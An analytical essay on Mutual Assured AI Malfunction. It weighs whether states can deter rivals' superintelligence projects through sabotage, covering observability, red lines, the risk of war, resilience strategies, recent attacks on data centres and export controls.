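In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney say it is unclear whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a prediction or a recommendation. A defender replied in the comments that it is both, since AI projects are vulnerable now and states should keep them that way. The second claim needs its own argument, because someone could agree that China can sabotage an American project and still want the United States to make that harder.

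### Knowing when to act

Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch within minutes, but nothing comparable exists for AI research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's AI progress is harder to observe reliably than proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) admit. A better training method, for example, might not change how a data centre looks from outside.

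Even fairly good intelligence could mislead a government if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a rival has twenty large data centres and one is running a recursion. The government's spies flag a dangerous site 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. On average they would flag 0.9 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so a flagged site would have only about a 32% chance of being the dangerous one.

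Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least calls for more transparency. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government that has publicly promised to act on a warning will find it harder to ignore a doubtful one.

It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM in its current form falls short of the standard conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

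Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is a usable red line, but they add that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit.

That comparison makes MAIM look more workable than it is, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a laboratory can hand over its research to AI gradually. To detect this, outsiders would need to know whether people were still making the important decisions, and the company itself might not be sure.

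How long a recursion takes also matters. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that one might take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If a rival needed two months to detect a recursion and one more to decide how to respond, a year-long recursion would leave it nine months to act. A six-week recursion would be over before the rival knew about it. The rival would then have to set its red line earlier, when the danger was less obvious and an attack harder to justify.

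### What a destroyed data centre would change

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would work for long. A company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, and new methods may let it spread the work over many sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr restates a related objection from an earlier essay he wrote with fellow RAND researchers Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller: neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

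For now, the largest projects are becoming more concentrated. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* lists plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, which would use roughly twice New York City's average electricity use, and a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana. A planned campus in Utah would have its own nine-gigawatt power station. If the best models can be trained only at a few sites like these, an attacker would need to hit only those few.

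The defender in Wildeford and Delaney's comments suggests that states might agree to keep their computing centralised for the sake of stability, even if they no longer had to. A government confident of winning the AI race would have little reason to agree.

The researchers and their ideas would also survive the loss of a building. Once a model is trained, the company can store copies of its weights elsewhere, so an attack would achieve even less. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to slow a bid for dominance while diplomats negotiate something better, and they don't claim that one attack would end a programme.

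Delaying a rival's project could be enough to remove its lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and China sets it back by a year. China would then be five months ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to attack China. Sabotage could produce a balance only if both sides stopped at about the same point, which would take an agreement. Without one, the victim might continue in secret, as Iraq did after losing its Osirak reactor.

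### The risk of war

A threat to attack a nuclear power may not be believable, because the attack could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

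In Wildeford and Delaney's account, three things have to be true for the threat to restrain the United States. China has to believe that an American superintelligence would dominate it. It has to prefer risking war to letting that happen. And the United States has to prefer slowing down to risking war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a policy institute in Washington, also breaks the case into three claims. Suppose each condition has a 60% chance of being true if the ones before it are:

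| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China never seriously threatens to attack | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 | 64% |
| China threatens and the United States slows down | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 22% |
| China threatens and the United States continues | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 14% |

In the last row, China has to attack or back down. These figures are invented, but they show how a threat that looks fairly plausible at each step could fail most of the time, with some failures being very dangerous.

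Hendrycks and Khoja reply that having no rules would be worse, because they expect frightened states to attack anyway, with less warning and more misunderstanding. They think people will come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a country that stops its programme because of a threat loses much the same thing as one whose rival destroys the programme, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. This seems right, but it means MAIM would do more to slow and discourage the most dangerous route to superintelligence than to prevent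 superintelligence altogether.

The case for MAIM is strongest if states already fear a rival's superintelligence enough to attack. Mazarr finds little sign of this fear in Washington, where officials assume they can stay ahead, or in Beijing, where they emphasize adopting AI. If he is right, a doctrine of mutual sabotage meant to manage this fear could instead create it.

### When leaders would be most tempted

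Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set aside whether AGI is technically likely and asked what leaders would do if progress towards it continued. They built a framework of the variables that affect the pressure for preventive war. The main considerations are what leaders expect from AGI and what they expect from an attack:

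| Leaders' belief about | More pressure to attack | Less pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change in power | AGI will bring explosive growth or decisive weapons | Its benefits will be limited or uneven |
| Speed | The change is close and there is little time to act | It will take many years |
| Duration | The first country will keep its lead | Others will soon catch up |
| The rival's intentions | It will use its power against them | It will leave them alone |
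| Result of an attack | A long delay at a bearable cost | A quick recovery, or a general war |

Each of these beliefs strengthens the effect of the others. A leader who expected decisive weapons but thought China would copy them within months would have little reason to start a war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, argues that the danger is greatest when leaders expect both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and believe they have only a short time to act.

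Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one first. A country that already has AGI might expect to win easily. A country without it has more to fear, but would be attacking a stronger opponent on the basis of a forecast. The United States did not attack to keep its atomic monopoly, but it had too few bombs to be confident of winning.

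If beliefs matter this much, warning politicians about AGI could be risky. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws this implication from the RAND work in his newsletter, Import AI. People who think AGI will be extremely powerful want governments to understand that, but the better governments understand it, the more tempted they may be to attack. Keeping governments ignorant would hardly be safer, because they could find out suddenly and have no plan.

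Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, replies that speed makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Burdette and Demelash's framework gives Brundage some support, since leaders who think they are running out of time are more likely to attack. Kreps's proposal also requires transparency, which rivals in a hurry are unlikely to offer.

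### The CNAS report and its headlines

Explanations of MAIM usually present China as the country that threatens to attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also considers the reverse. In it, Jacob Stokes, who worked in the Obama White House, asks what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first, perhaps through a surprise advance in robotics.

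Stokes thinks the government should examine options such as diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. Stokes notes that ordinary bombs could destroy a data centre, but warns that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries. Officials would have to work out which sites to hit, with what weapons, and how likely the attack would be to cause a general war.

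The press made this sound like a call for war. The German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) translates as "Crazy proposal: US should bomb China's AGI data centres". The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, made the same mistake in its title. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) had a more accurate headline, because Stokes does want officials to consider strikes, but none of the three titles mentioned his warnings.

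Stokes recommends a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene". His other eight recommendations include talks with China about AI, better tracking of AI progress and limits on American help to Chinese developers. He also advises preparing to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft would narrow the gap without destroying anything, and would probably carry less risk of war. The defender of MAIM who answered Wildeford and Delaney counts theft as a mild form of sabotage because it takes away the leader's advantage.

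William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over what they might do in future. A serious planning exercise could well convince officials that a strike was a bad idea, as Robert Johnson's study of China's nuclear plants helped to do in 1964. But the exercise would be secret, and if Beijing learned only that the Pentagon was choosing targets, it might start hiding its data centres or planning strikes of its own.

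Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for bombing. He argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into useful and affordable products and weapons. He also finds that Chinese AI work isn't yet guided by the pursuit of AGI the way Silicon Valley's is. If both judgements are right, an attack would prevent a smaller and less likely loss than the one assumed in the MAIM argument.

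### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is close to the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt.

He objects that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Deterrence worked because each side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so neither gained by attacking. MAIM would instead give each side a standing reason to attack first. He and his RAND colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

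Mazarr's alternative depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, because some discoveries will still need slow experiments and factories will still have to make the products. No single moment would then give one country complete control, and the more serious dangers would be smaller ones that accumulate, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen. If Mazarr is wrong and progress suddenly accelerates, a promise not to attack might not last long. METR's findings about Anthropic are some evidence that progress is accelerating, but by far less than the leap that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

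Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give similar advice but rely less on gradual progress. The name comes from nuclear planning, in which a force that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against any new weapons AI gives its enemies. They aim to avoid disaster whichever country leads and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

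Resilience is attractive because nobody has to predict when AGI will arrive or how powerful it will be, but it is vague about the worst case. If a superintelligence could defeat every defence, resilience would not be enough, and a government would again have to choose between an agreement and an attack. James Fearon, in the same RAND collection as Kreps and Brundage, thinks this case is unlikely because a nuclear power can use decoys, hide weapons and find other ways to deliver them, and an attacker could never fully test its plan.

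The main disagreement with MAIM is about whether to protect data centres. Cold War strategists generally thought that protecting missiles was stabilising, because it kept retaliation possible, and that protecting cities was destabilising, because it might make a country think it could survive a war it started. A data centre could be like either. If it runs hospitals, banks and the army's logistics, protecting it makes an attack less tempting and threatens nobody. But the same building may also be training a system meant to overpower other countries, and protecting that work looks like preparation for aggression.

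Mazarr's proposal has a related difficulty, because he recommends reassurance and transparency but also hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. A rival may not feel reassured if it can no longer find the data centres. Spare capacity and better computer security would avoid most of this problem, because they make the industry harder to disable without making it harder to observe.

Mueller, in an essay for the same collection, sorts the ways to avert an attack into three familiar kinds. A country can make an attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking, such as a share of the technology. Threats of retaliation are least useful against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Protection and inducements are therefore better answers to the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder, which a cautious rival would try first.

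### Attacks on AI facilities so far

No government has been publicly shown to have sabotaged a rival's attempt to build frontier AI. This is only moderate evidence that none has tried. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a victim might mistake sabotage for a fault, and a company that discovered sabotage might keep quiet. Governments and companies have documented a good deal of theft, but stealing a method doesn't stop its owner from using it.

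The known attacks on data centres and AI training had other purposes:

| Date | Event | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | A Russian missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre | To disrupt the government during the invasion |
| 2024 | An intern interfered with AI training at the Chinese company ByteDance | Reportedly a personal grievance |
| March 2026 | Iranian attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Retaliation for the American and Israeli attack on Iran |
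| About a month later | An attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai | Part of the same campaign |
| April 2026 | A strike destroyed a computing centre at Sharif University in Tehran | Disputed |

*Data Center Warfare* counts three damaged Amazon sites, although many reports mentioned only two. The damage interrupted banking and payment services. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. Nothing suggests that Iran expected to delay American progress towards AGI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract enemies who want to cause this kind of harm. Companies that train their best models in the Gulf would therefore be exposed to wars that have nothing to do with AI.

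None of these events is a clear case of a state using force to keep a rival from developing advanced AI. The strike on Sharif University's computing centre comes closest to an attack on AI research, but its purpose is disputed and Iran was not a contender to build AGI.

### Export controls as denial without force

The United States relies mainly on export controls to hold back Chinese AI. In October 2022 it broadly restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It has since tightened the rules several times and occasionally loosened them, as when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip.

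American export controls have the same purpose as a preventive attack, but they use no force and leave the rival with everything it already has. They mostly target a bottleneck, the supply of advanced chips. Chinese researchers can still read American papers and publish their own, although the rules restrict Americans from helping some Chinese factories make such chips.

The export controls have had some effect, but it is hard to measure. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power because of both the controls and a lack of money. Those laboratories would probably have less computing power than American ones even without the controls. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* describes the controls as having "diminishing effectiveness" and argues that AI has no single threshold that gives a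 country a permanent advantage.

In MAIM's terms, refusing to sell chips is a much milder response than sabotage. A government can announce export controls, adjust them and offer to lift them in exchange for concessions. But the controls also give the rival a reason to build its own chip supply, as China is trying to do, which would eventually make them less useful.

Denying a rival supplies can still lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in response to its expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders decided to seize oil in Southeast Asia before their reserves ran down, and attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering. China would find it harder to get chips by force. Most of the best chips are made in Taiwan, but the factories there rely on foreign machines, parts and engineers, and would probably stop working soon after an invasion.
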